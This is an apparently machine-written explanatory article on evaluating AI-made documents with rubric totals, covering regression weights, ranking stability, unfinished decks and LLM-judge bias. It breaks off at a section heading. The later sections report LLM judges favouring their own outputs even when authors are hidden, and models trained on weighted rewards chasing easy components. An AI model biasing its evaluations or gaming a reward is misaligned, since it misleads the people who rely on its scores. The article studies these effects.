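| People want different things | Compare how often two people disagree with how often one person changes their own answer. |

Only the first four cases are reasons to change the rubric or the judge. In the fifth, the total may be more accurate than the overall judgement. In the sixth, no single total can match everyone's judgement.

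### Regressing overall marks on component scores

The bicycle-parts company could test several of these causes with one set of data. The operations director would give each of 60 decks an overall mark from 0 to 10 without seeing any component scores, and the LLM judge would score the components separately. If the director gave both kinds of score, a halo effect could make the rubric seem to explain more than it does.

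A regression then finds the numbers that best predict the marks:

mark = b₀ + b₁ × content + b₂ × rendering + b₃ × design + residual

Suppose b₀ is −1.0 and the three coefficients are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.25. Dividing each coefficient by their sum gives weights of 67% for content, 10% for rendering and 24% for design, compared with 50%, 20% and 30% in the rubric. For the first warehouse deck, the prediction is

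−1.0 + 0.70 × 7 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.3

The director gave the deck a 4, so the residual is −2.3. Refitting accounts for only 0.8 of the original 3.1-point gap, and some of that comes from b₀, which allows for the director marking more harshly than the judge. The next step is to read the director's comments on the decks with the most negative residuals. If many of the comments mention charts that distract from the argument, that is probably the component the rubric is missing.

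To compare the causes, the company can try increasingly detailed predictions. It should test each one on decks that it left out when fitting the coefficients. The results might look like this:

| Prediction of the director's mark | Correlation with the actual mark |
| --- | --- |
| Total with the rubric's weights | 0.55 |
| Judge's component scores with fitted weights | 0.58 |
| The same, plus whether the deck has a critical fault | 0.60 |
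| The same, but with people's component scores | 0.63 |
| The same, plus how well the charts support the argument | 0.80 |

The missing component matters most here. The weights, the critical faults and the judge's errors each change the correlation by only 0.02 or 0.03, which could be chance, since a correlation of 0.6 across 60 decks has a standard error of about 0.08. Each gain also depends on the order in which the company makes the changes.

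The director's consistency limits how high the correlation can go. If the director marks 20 decks again a few weeks later and the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.81, even a perfect prediction of the director's underlying judgement would have a correlation of only about √0.81 = 0.90 with either set. A rubric total that already has a correlation of 0.80 with the director's marks therefore leaves little to explain.

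The coefficients can be misleading even when the predictions are good. If every deck renders properly, rendering may get a coefficient near zero, even though the director would reject a deck with blank slides. If content and design scores are very similar, a few decks can shift much of the weight from one to the other. An unreliable component tends to get a smaller coefficient, even if people care about it a lot.

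When people compare two decks on the same task, the usual model is logistic regression:

chance of preferring deck A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is deck A's score on a component minus deck B's, and each w is a fitted weight. If deck A always appears first, b accounts for any tendency to choose the first deck. Suppose b is 0, content has a weight of 0.8 and design has a weight of 0.4. If deck A scores one point lower on content and three points higher on design, x is −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, and the model gives deck A a 60% chance of winning.

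*JudgeProfile* fits models like this to LLM judges' opinions of two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Fitting the weights to reference labels, which record people's preferences or a benchmark's answers, raised agreement with those labels on new pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, averaged over 21 judges. When the researchers varied the number of labelled pairs on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256. For four judges, the six most important attributes worked nearly as well as all 87.

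A company with several types of document may have few comparisons for each. To handle this, *EcomWriteBench* pulls the weights for each task towards those for its category, and the category weights towards a shared set. A task then gets unusual weights only if its data strongly support them. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which people showed a clear preference, so its agreement figures leave out the hardest cases.

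A rubric can predict people's overall preferences well and still be incomplete. *SpeechCritic* (2026) tests whether people's votes on five qualities of speech predict which of two samples they prefer overall. Adding up the five results worked as well as a more flexible model, which predicted 92.1% of the overall choices. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the five qualities exhaustive. They excluded pairs without a majority for either sample, which probably made the choices easier to predict.

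A poor fit can reveal a problem with the marks. *Autorubric* uses regression to recover the points for each criterion from students' exam marks. On three questions, the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. On the fourth, they explained only 54.2%, partly because 13 students had received full marks although every criterion was recorded as unmet. The teaching assistants had evidently seen that the answers were right and skipped the checklist.

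Before blaming the weights, the company should check how well the judge agrees with people on each component. *ReDeck* (2026), which evaluates slide decks, drops a component from the main score if the judge's agreement with the majority of annotators falls below 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Aesthetics came closest to being dropped, at 0.57. This test can identify a component that is badly measured, but not one that is missing from the rubric.

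### Lesson materials and legal work

A rubric can miss differences that people describe clearly. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2025) compared three ways of generating maths and science activities with the same language model. The first used a simple prompt, and the second passed the work through a chain of specialised AI agents. In the third, three agents with different teaching styles wrote drafts, criticised one another's work and revised it. Twenty teachers scored the activities on four criteria, for a maximum of 11 points, and wrote comments.

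| System | Average rubric total | Teachers' comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborating agents | 10.05 | Creative, with a real-world context and ready-made worksheets |
| Simple prompt | 9.55 | Relevant, but basic and often incomplete |
| Chain of agents | 9.05 | Well structured, but sometimes generic |

The totals did not differ significantly in the main statistical test (p = 0.083). Of the four criteria, only active learning did. The people who commented clearly favoured the collaborating agents, and they often treated the chain of agents as an improvement on the simple prompt, although the chain's total was lower.

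The rubric covered alignment with learning objectives, active learning, feedback, and interaction between students. It had no criterion for creativity or for whether a teacher could use the materials without more preparation. Scores were also close to the maximum, with even the lowest total at 82%. An LLM judge using the same rubric gave every system full marks on two of the four criteria.

This is good evidence of a missing component, but weaker evidence about the teachers' overall preferences. The researchers summarised the comments themselves, and comments aren't overall marks. The teachers' agreement on the rubric was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was −0.016), though kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone gives high scores. The teachers took only 15 to 30 minutes each, so they can't have read many of the 30 activities closely, and some of the disagreement may come from differences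 between activities. Asking each teacher which activity they would use the next day would have given a clearer comparison.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated rubric scores from overall preferences more carefully, using 30 legal tasks such as analysing a court order or drafting advice to a client. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality, defined by properties such as analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. On each task, a lawyer either scored the three versions with an expert's rubric or compared them two at a time. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

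| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-quality version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations differ so much partly because they combine many judgements. The study has about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on a task. If 17 independent votes are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, that falls to about 64%.

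The lawyers' scores varied widely, so the rubric wasn't saturated overall. But in about three quarters of the criterion comparisons, the better and worse versions got the same score. Removing the penalties hardly changed this result. The rubric may have given points for the right contents without measuring the depth and judgement that separated the versions.

Length complicates this result, because the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker versions to reverse which was longer, then had lawyers make 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version was associated with length. If that share applied to the whole study, the comparisons would have favoured the better version only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54.2%.

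Some of that length may have made the advice better, since careful legal advice has to cover exceptions. Length may also have raised the rubric scores. The study therefore shows that this rubric's scores largely didn't reflect differences the lawyers noticed, but it can't show how much of what they noticed was better legal reasoning.

### Faults that people miss

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that overall judgements can miss important faults. It tested AI systems on 100 tasks that required spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Investment bankers wrote the rubrics, which average 150 criteria, and an LLM judge opened the files to check them. In a separate study, bankers compared two AI systems' work on the same task without knowing which system had produced which piece.

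When the systems were GPT-5.4 and the much weaker Grok 4, the one with the higher rubric score won 97.8% of the overall comparisons. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were closer:

| Question | Agreement with the rubric score | Implied count, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which has better formatting? | 51.7% | 15 of 29 |
| Which is more accurate? | 82.6% | 19 of 23 |
| Which is better overall? | 75.9% | 22 of 29 |

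The bankers who advised on the rubrics wanted technical correctness to count for much more than presentation, so the low agreement on formatting isn't surprising. Evaluators should include close pairs, such as the comparison with Grok 4, because the rubric would have seemed almost perfect on the easy pairs alone.

Claude's work often looked good, but most of the key values in its spreadsheets were fixed numbers instead of formulas, so the results would not update if a banker changed the purchase price. The researchers later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, and many admitted that they had missed checks like this one. The rubric revealed a fault that the bankers themselves considered serious, so in those cases the total was more likely to be right than their overall judgement. Nobody asked the people who ranked PresentBench's decks a similar question.

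The bankers' work also shows how a total can hide a serious flaw. The most important, or critical, criteria in their rubrics carry 10 points each. If the average across all criteria is 5 points, a rubric with 150 criteria has 750 points, so a document that fails one critical criterion loses only 1.3% of them. The researchers warn that work scoring above 95% may still be unfit to send to a client. GPT-5.4, the best system, passed every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks.

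In 172 assessments of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, bankers never chose "sendable as-is". Lau and colleagues therefore counted work as acceptable if it needed only light edits, and looked for the rubric score that best predicted this. Work that scored at least 80% was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below that threshold. A second banker's opinion was about as informative, with a ratio of 3.68.

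Even with this ratio, most of the work above the threshold could be unacceptable. If 10% of the work below the threshold were acceptable, 33.5% of the work above it would be, and about two thirds of the apparent passes would need more than light edits. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest ratio on these same ratings, so the ratio may be lower on new work.

Experts can rely on appearances even when asked about content. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared the outlines, content and references of AI-written literature surveys. The scoring method agreed with the experts less on content than on outlines or references. After comparing the experts' answers to the three questions, the researchers suspect that titles and headings partly influenced the judgements about content.

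People may notice more errors if the question mentions accuracy and they can see the source. For *SlideLab* (2026), 15 volunteers saw research papers, each with four decks about it. The volunteers, who included some of the papers' authors, had to choose the deck they would present at a real conference, considering accuracy and coverage as well as design. They chose SlideLab's deck 96 times out of 120. An author might well notice a wrong result without looking it up, but the choices alone don't show how carefully anyone checked. An evaluator could find out by adding a few known errors to some decks and counting how many people report them.

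### When people disagree with one another

An average overall mark can hide different preferences. In a small human study in *JudgeProfile*, seven people compared responses on specific attributes and chose the better one overall. On 21 cases where LLM judges had disagreed, two people agreed about an attribute 92.8% of the time, but agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time. They mostly saw the same differences but weighted them differently. The researchers picked the cases and attributes to make such differences visible, so these figures don't show how common the pattern is.

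At the warehouse company, the finance director might accept a dull deck if it lists every cost, while the sales director wants one that can persuade the board in ten minutes. Weights fitted to the average of their marks could produce a ranking that neither would choose. If their marks differ by more than noise, the company could fit separate weights for each director.

Asking people to repeat a judgement helps to separate inconsistency from settled differences in taste. In *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), 33 people compared web-page versions of complex documents. Two people gave exactly the same answer 62.30% of the time. When the same person saw a comparison again without being told, the answers matched 73.23% of the time. Since people disagreed with one another in about 38% of cases and with themselves in about 27%, much of the disagreement between people probably came from inconsistency.

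Averaging can reduce that inconsistency. Removing any one of the 33 people left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. The researchers also fitted weights to people's preferences on seven of eight blocks of data, used them to predict the eighth, and repeated this for every block. The predicted ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.915.

If the two directors are each consistent but still disagree, more ratings won't settle the matter. The company has to decide whose judgement the total should predict, or give each director a separate total.

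## Comparing models on a weighted total

A company choosing between AI systems usually averages each system's total scores over a set of documents and picks the system with the highest average. The ranking can depend on a single weight, on which model judged one component, or on how the evaluator scores decks that a system never finished.

All three problems affect the results in *Learning to Present*. Kumar and Arunachalam gave six models the same 48 business briefs, from quarterly results to investor pitches. Two were the small model Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on the rubric total. The others were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. Stronger models have come out since, but comparing them would raise the same problems.

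| Component (weight) | Opus | Llama | Sonnet | Trained Qwen | Base Qwen | GPT OSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure (1) | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| Rendering (2) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.708 | 0.309 |
| Design from code (1.5) | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.658 | 0.492 | 0.241 |
| Design from screenshot (1.5) | 0.568 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.539 | 0.397 | 0.184 |
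| Content (2) | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.783 | 0.604 | 0.270 |
| Reconstruction (2) | 0.616 | 0.615 | 0.567 | 0.530 | 0.412 | 0.199 |
| Published total | 0.794 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.724 | 0.544 | 0.249 |
| Decks finished, out of 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 34 | 15 |

Every number in this table comes from the paper. The recalculations that follow are new, and they use only these published figures.

A comparison should start by checking that the weights reproduce the published totals. For Opus, the weighted scores add up to 0.960 + 2.000 + 1.1415 + 0.852 + 1.756 + 1.232 = 7.9415, and dividing by 10 gives the published 0.794. The other five totals also match. The check also resolves a discrepancy in Llama's structure score, which is 0.930 in the paper's text and 0.949 in its table. Only 0.949 produces the published total of 0.779.

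### How much of the ranking depends on the weights

Opus leads Llama by 0.015. Each component's contribution to that lead is its weight times the difference in scores, divided by 10. Design from code contributes 1.5 × 0.101 / 10 = 0.0152, slightly more than the whole lead. Content reduces the lead by 0.0050, and the remaining components together add back almost exactly that much. Without design from code, Opus scores 0.8000 and Llama 0.8005, a gap small enough to come from rounding in the published scores.

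Even with the tie, Opus stays ahead at any code-design weight above about 0.04, not only at 1.5, so its first place is fairly safe if the scores are right. But the size of its lead depends almost entirely on the code-design component, which Opus itself scored.

Rendering has 20% of the stated weight, but it adds exactly 0.2 to each of the top three totals, so it doesn't affect their order. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that averages implicitly give more weight to tasks with more room for improvement.

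The next table shows how much the order of the top three depends on the weights. The third column shows the effect of changing one weight at a time while the others stay fixed. The last column gives the share of weightings that keep the published order, if every way of dividing the 10 points of weight among the six components is equally likely.

| Order | Lead | Change that reverses it | Share of weightings that keep it |
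| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus above Llama | 0.015 | Design from code below 0.04, or content above 7.9 | 93% |
| Opus above Sonnet | 0.019 | Content above 34 | 99.9% |
| Llama above Sonnet | 0.005 | Design from code above 2.2, reconstruction below 1.05, or design from screenshot above 12.9 | 62% |

Llama narrowly beats Sonnet for second place. Giving clean code slightly more weight, or halving the weight of reconstruction because it relies on matching words, would put Sonnet ahead.

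Many of the weightings in the last column are absurd, such as giving nine tenths of the total to structure. A narrower test lets each weight fall to half its value or rise to double. Opus stays ahead of Sonnet under every combination, and ahead of Llama in all but one. In that case, the content weight doubles and all the others halve, and Llama leads by about 0.0002. Llama's lead over Sonnet disappears once the code-design weight doubles.

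In *A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings*, Gucciardi (2015) recommends varying the scaling and the aggregation rule as well as the weights. Each competitor then gets a distribution of ranks instead of one rank. Gucciardi used this method to rank European Union countries by sustainability, but a table of model scores has the same form.

### Dominance and voting

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The dominant model then has the higher total under any positive weights. Each of the top three models dominates the trained Qwen model, which dominates the base model, which dominates GPT OSS. This fixes the order of 12 of the 15 pairs, leaving only the three pairs among the top three models.

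Dominance can still rest on tiny differences. Llama beats the trained model on design from code by 0.660 to 0.658, and a second run of the same briefs could easily reverse that. Dominance also depends on how failures are scored, which matters a great deal for the bottom three.

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to treat each component as a vote. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rules from voting theory for ranking systems by their order on each criterion. One of its ideas is the Condorcet winner, a system that beats every other system in a head-to-head vote. Opus is the Condorcet winner here. Against both Llama and Sonnet, it wins on four components, loses on content and ties on rendering. Llama beats Sonnet on three components and loses on two.

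The vote agrees with the weighted total, but it ignores the size of each difference. Opus's lead of 0.001 over Llama on reconstruction counts as much as its lead of 0.101 on design from code. The result also still depends on the choice of components, since a rubric that scores design twice gives design two votes.

### How stable rankings are in other benchmarks

The choice of aggregation rule has changed published rankings. *What are the best systems?* (2022) compared averaging with a rule based on ranks on several benchmarks of language systems. The full rankings were highly correlated, at 0.80 or above, but the two rules still produced different best systems. Rankings from averaging also changed more when tasks were added or removed.

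More recent tests of documents and other complex output have found that model rankings change little when the weights change. For BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues ranked nine models under different rubric weights. No model moved more than one place. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, was at least 0.944, which means that at most one of the 36 pairs of models swapped order.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 models under 88,913 sets of weights in *HandWorldBench*, a benchmark that scores AI-generated videos of hands handling objects. The same model always came first, and 47 of the 55 pairs of models kept the same order throughout, but the middle ranks changed. A total can also reveal little about one component. Hand2World ranks last overall but has the highest average of the published hand-fidelity scores.

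The rank correlation between two rankings can be high even when they disagree on the two models a reader is choosing between. If Opus and Llama changed places, Kendall's tau for the six slide models would still be 0.87, since 14 of the 15 pairs would keep their order. A company deciding between Opus and Llama would care only about the pair that changed.

A ranking can stay the same under different weights and still be wrong. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes agreement with a published leaderboard as a check on sensitivity, not a measure of whether the ranking is correct. If a judge overrates one model on every component, changing the weights won't reveal the error.

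### Decks that a model never finished

A model's average total combines how often it finishes a deck with how good the finished decks are. Kumar and Arunachalam publish completion rates separately, but they also seem to score unfinished decks as zero on every component. For the three models with failures, the rendering scores of 0.958, 0.708 and 0.309 nearly match the completion rates of 95.8%, 70.8% and 31.2%. The slide counts are also consistent with this, since the base model averaged 5.2 slides per brief, or 7.3 per finished deck, which matches the average for the models that finished every deck.

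If every unfinished deck scored zero throughout, then

average total = completion rate × average total of the finished decks

so dividing the published total by the completion rate gives the quality of the finished decks:

| Model | Published total | Completion rate | Total per finished deck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.794 | 100% | 0.794 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.779 | 100% | 0.779 |
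| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 100% | 0.775 |
| Trained Qwen | 0.724 | 95.8% | 0.756 |
| Base Qwen | 0.544 | 70.8% | 0.768 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.249 | 31.2% | 0.797 |

GPT OSS goes from last place to first. The trained model falls slightly behind the model it started from. Kumar and Arunachalam report that training raised quality by 33%, but that figure is the product of a 35% rise in completion and a fall of about 2% in the average total of finished decks. On these figures, the whole gain came from the model learning to finish more of its decks.

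That conclusion may not hold, because the models didn't finish the same briefs. GPT OSS finished only 15, and they may have been the easy ones. The trained model finished at least 12 briefs that the base model didn't, and those may have been hard. Suppose it finished the same 34 briefs as the base model plus 12 more. If it matched the base model's 0.768 on the shared 34, it must have averaged 0.72 on the other 12, which would be unsurprising for briefs the base model didn't finish.

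The win record also suggests that training may have slightly improved the finished decks, although the averages point the other way. Kumar and Arunachalam report that the trained model beat the base model on 34 briefs, tied on 2 and lost on 12. The base model left 14 decks unfinished and the trained model left 2, so 12 to 14 of those wins were against a deck that scored zero. That leaves 20 to 22 wins and 10 to 12 losses on briefs that both models finished. If the finished decks were equally good, a record that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten.

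Kumar and Arunachalam released all 288 runs with their final quality scores, so anyone can check whether unfinished decks scored zero and then compare two models on only the briefs that both finished.

Which figure a buyer should use depends on how serious a failure is for them. GPT OSS failed mainly because it didn't follow the required format for tool calls, which the company running it might be able to fix in software. If the company can detect failures automatically and retry, and each attempt has an independent 31% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one finished deck 78% of the time. Retrying won't help if the model always fails on certain briefs. A company that needs a deck within an hour, with nobody supervising, should count every failure as zero.

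Evaluators also have to choose how to score an attempt that fails only some criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* combines factual checks with experts' ratings on five criteria. Its strict score is zero for any attempt that gets a zero on one or more criteria, while its relaxed score has no such rule.

| Agent | Attempts with a zero, out of 70 | Relaxed score | Strict score |
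| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 7 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 21 | 57.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 50.2 | 38.5 |

Under strict scoring, the order stays the same, but Claude's deficit against o3 doubles from 11.3 points to 22.9. All seven of o3's rejected attempts already had a zero on every criterion, so strict scoring barely lowered their scores. Claude's 29 rejected attempts had about two zeros each and lost an average of 28 points. Some of them would have been useful to a consultant who could repair the bad part, and the relaxed score reflects that. The strict score is closer to what a client would experience if nobody checked the documents first.

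### When the judge is one of the competitors

Opus scored the design of every deck, including its own. Kumar and Arunachalam argue that bias can't explain their results. They report that the trained model came first on 5 of the 48 briefs and beat Opus on 4 of those 5, even though Opus was the judge. One of these figures must be wrong, because a model that comes first outright on 5 briefs has beaten Opus on all 5. Across all 48 briefs, the trained model beat Opus on 12.

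Those wins don't rule out bias, because a judge that favors its own model can still score another model higher. Suppose Opus gave its own decks 0.05 too much on both design scores. Its total would rise by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is its whole lead over Llama. The trained model could still have won its best briefs, but by less than it would have without the bias.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this directly. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias compares rankings of the same answer:

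self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is +2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a strong model doesn't look biased just for ranking its own strong answers highly.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The clearest evidence against the argument in *Learning to Present* comes from the weakest models. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above its competitors' only 18.8% of the time, yet still placed them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. For Qwen 3.5 122B, the figures were 30.2% and 0.73. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above its competitors' 99.4% of the time, mostly because the other judges also ranked them best.

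Hiding the models' names is a poor safeguard against self-preference, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the same 200 questions. The judges probably respond to a style or way of reasoning that resembles their own. The study has no completed review by doctors, so it can't establish which judges were most accurate, only that each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

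Models can still favor their own work when they judge it on yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, so the right answer was known. Most judges were more likely to wrongly pass a criterion when the work was their own, even on tests of computer code. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with doctors' criteria, they compared each judge with a panel of five models and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own work by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. The bias affected penalties more than positive criteria, and it was also greater on subjective topics such as communication.

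Pombal and colleagues also cite research showing that a judge can favour models trained on data it generated. This further weakens the argument in *Learning to Present*. The Qwen model learned from prompts taken from Opus's runs, with a reward that included Opus's marks for design, so any bias might have helped both models in the comparison.

The published scores give conflicting evidence on whether the judge favors code written in its own family's style. Opus leads Llama by 0.101 when the judge reads code but by only 0.022 when it looks at screenshots. Sonnet's leads over Llama are 0.067 and 0.004. These gaps would fit such a bias, but they would also fit two Claude models that write tidier code with little visible effect. GPT OSS's scores are evidence against bias, because its finished decks would average 0.771 for design from code if its failures scored zero, slightly above Opus's 0.761.

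A second judge from another developer could settle it, because the decks are saved. Judges differ in severity, so the comparison has to subtract that:

excess = (Opus's mark for Opus − outside judge's mark for Opus) − (Opus's mark for Llama − outside judge's mark for Llama)

If an outside judge gave the two models 0.70 and 0.65 for design from code, the excess would be 0.061 − 0.010 = 0.051. That component has 15% of the weight, so self-preference would account for 0.008 of the total, about half of Opus's lead.

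*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use tools for financial tasks, made a similar check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first judged 13 models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the same work. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. An earlier DeepSeek model stayed in tenth place under the new judge, which is weak evidence against favouritism because its score could have risen without changing its rank.

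Using several judges also helps. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. If a judge comes from the same family as a competitor, it's simplest to leave out that judge's marks for that competitor, provided the evaluator has first corrected all the judges for severity.

### Whether a lead is larger than chance

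Even with perfect judges and agreed weights, 48 briefs are a small sample. Since every model got the same briefs, the evaluator should subtract one model's total from the other's on each brief and calculate an interval for the average difference. Hard briefs lower both totals, so subtracting removes much of the variation.

Suppose each model's totals have a standard deviation of 0.10 from brief to brief, and the two models' totals have a correlation of 0.7. The standard deviation of the difference is then

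√(0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.077

and the standard error of the average over 48 briefs is 0.077/√48 = 0.011. The 95% interval for Opus's lead over Llama would run from about −0.007 to 0.037. Treating the two sets of totals as unrelated would nearly double its width. Under these assumptions, it would take a little over 100 briefs for the interval to exclude zero. The real spread is in the released runs and could be larger or smaller.

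In a paired test on the consulting benchmark's 70 tasks, o3's 22.9-point lead over Claude was clearly more than chance, but its lead of almost 9 points over Gemini was not. Opus's lead over Llama is much smaller, equivalent to 1.5 points.

Running the same brief several times shows how much a model's output varies. Lau and colleagues ran each model three times on their 100 banking tasks. Average scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points between runs, and the ranking was the same every time. Neighbouring models in a ranking can still be close, however. The split between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 54% to 46%, whereas GPT-5.2 outscored Grok 4 on 98% of tasks.

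### What pairwise ratings leave out

Many leaderboards avoid totals and use Elo ratings, or the closely related Bradley–Terry model, to turn head-to-head results into one number per model. This works well if the models really lie on a single scale. Three systems on three briefs show what happens if they don't:

| | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
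| Brief 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Brief 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A beats B on two of the three briefs, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Each system wins half its contests, so all three get the same rating, which predicts an even match for every pair. The ratings show neither the cycle nor A's disastrous second deck.

The second problem occurred in the consulting benchmark. Gemini had the best score on 26.3 of the 70 tasks, counting ties as fractions, and o3 on 24.8. But o3 had the higher average because it failed badly on fewer tasks. Someone who can run several agents and choose the best report might want to include Gemini, while someone who can use only one agent has good reason to prefer o3.

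Elo ratings can also hide a judge's inconsistency. Feuer and colleagues found that on Arena-Hard Auto, the component scores explained the ratings far better than they explained the raw verdicts. Converting verdicts to Elo ratings counts a strong preference as three weak ones and discards the rest of the detail. Part of the improvement is legitimate, since a rating combines verdicts on hundreds of requests and random errors cancel. But combining verdicts doesn't remove a preference that the rubric doesn't mention, such as one for a certain style, and readers can't detect that preference from the ratings.

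Ratings are also relative, so the best of several unusable systems still ranks first. In Lau and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 on 70% of tasks, equivalent to a lead of about 147 Elo points, but only 16% of GPT-5.4's work scored high enough to count as nearly ready to send. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by including human professionals on the same scale.

### Publishing a comparison

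A company comparing two slide-making systems could publish the following alongside the totals:

1. The average score on each component, with a note of any component on which all the systems are at the top of the scale.
2. The number of decks that each system failed to finish, the average total with failures as zero, and the average on briefs that every system finished.
3. The average difference between each pair of systems on the same briefs, with an interval. If the interval includes zero, the systems should share a rank.
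4. The pairs in which one system dominates the other and, for the rest, the weight at which the order changes. The company should decide which range of weights is reasonable before it sees the scores, or it can choose a range that suits the result.
5. The scores from a second judge whose developer has no system in the comparison.
6. The decks themselves, with the score for every deck and component, so that a reader with different priorities can apply other weights.

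Based on the published averages, a fair ranking of the six slide models would put Opus first, though Opus scored its own decks and an outside judge might erase its lead over Llama. Llama and Sonnet would tie for second. The trained Qwen model would come fourth for anyone who can't tolerate unfinished decks. For everyone else, the order of the last three would stay open until someone compares them on briefs that all three finished.

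## Using the total as a training reward

A developer can also use the total to train the model that makes the decks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program or judge gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Training exposes flaws in the total much more than ranking does, because thousands of rounds will reinforce anything that raises the total, whether or not it improves the deck.

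All the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (attempt's total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

The procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that gives every deck two points too many does no harm. A saturated component therefore has no influence, and the model learns nothing from a prompt on which all the totals tie. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 training steps, all eight of one model's answers got full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts.

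### Normalising each component separately

Suppose the total is the sum of a content score and a layout score, each from 0 to 1, and a model makes four decks from one brief. The standard deviation of the four decks' scores is 0.20 for content and 0.02 for layout.

| Deck | Content | Layout | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
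| B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.94 | −0.90 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −1.09 | −2 |

The fifth column shows the normalised total, which depends almost entirely on content. Training reinforces deck A nearly as strongly as deck B, although A has the weaker layout. The last column shows the sum of separate advantages for content and layout. A difference of 0.04 in layout now counts as much as a difference of 0.40 in content, and training neither reinforces nor discourages decks A and C, which are each good at one thing.

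*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) proposes normalising each component separately because the usual method discards information. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task with two pass-or-fail checks, and the first attempt fails both. Under the usual method, the second attempt gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. With separate normalisation, passing both gives twice the advantage of passing one. The method then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that adding components doesn't make the training steps larger.

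The drawback is that separate normalisation can also magnify judging errors, as it did when Fan and colleagues tried to remove reward gain imbalance.

Changing a component's weight can affect training less than a developer might expect. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model solving maths problems received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to get, so the model maximised it within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

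A gate that let only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. Accuracy on a hard set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The experiments covered maths, code and tool use, not documents. A model trained to write slides could easily follow the same pattern, improving its layout before its argument because layout is easier to learn.

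### A success with slide layout

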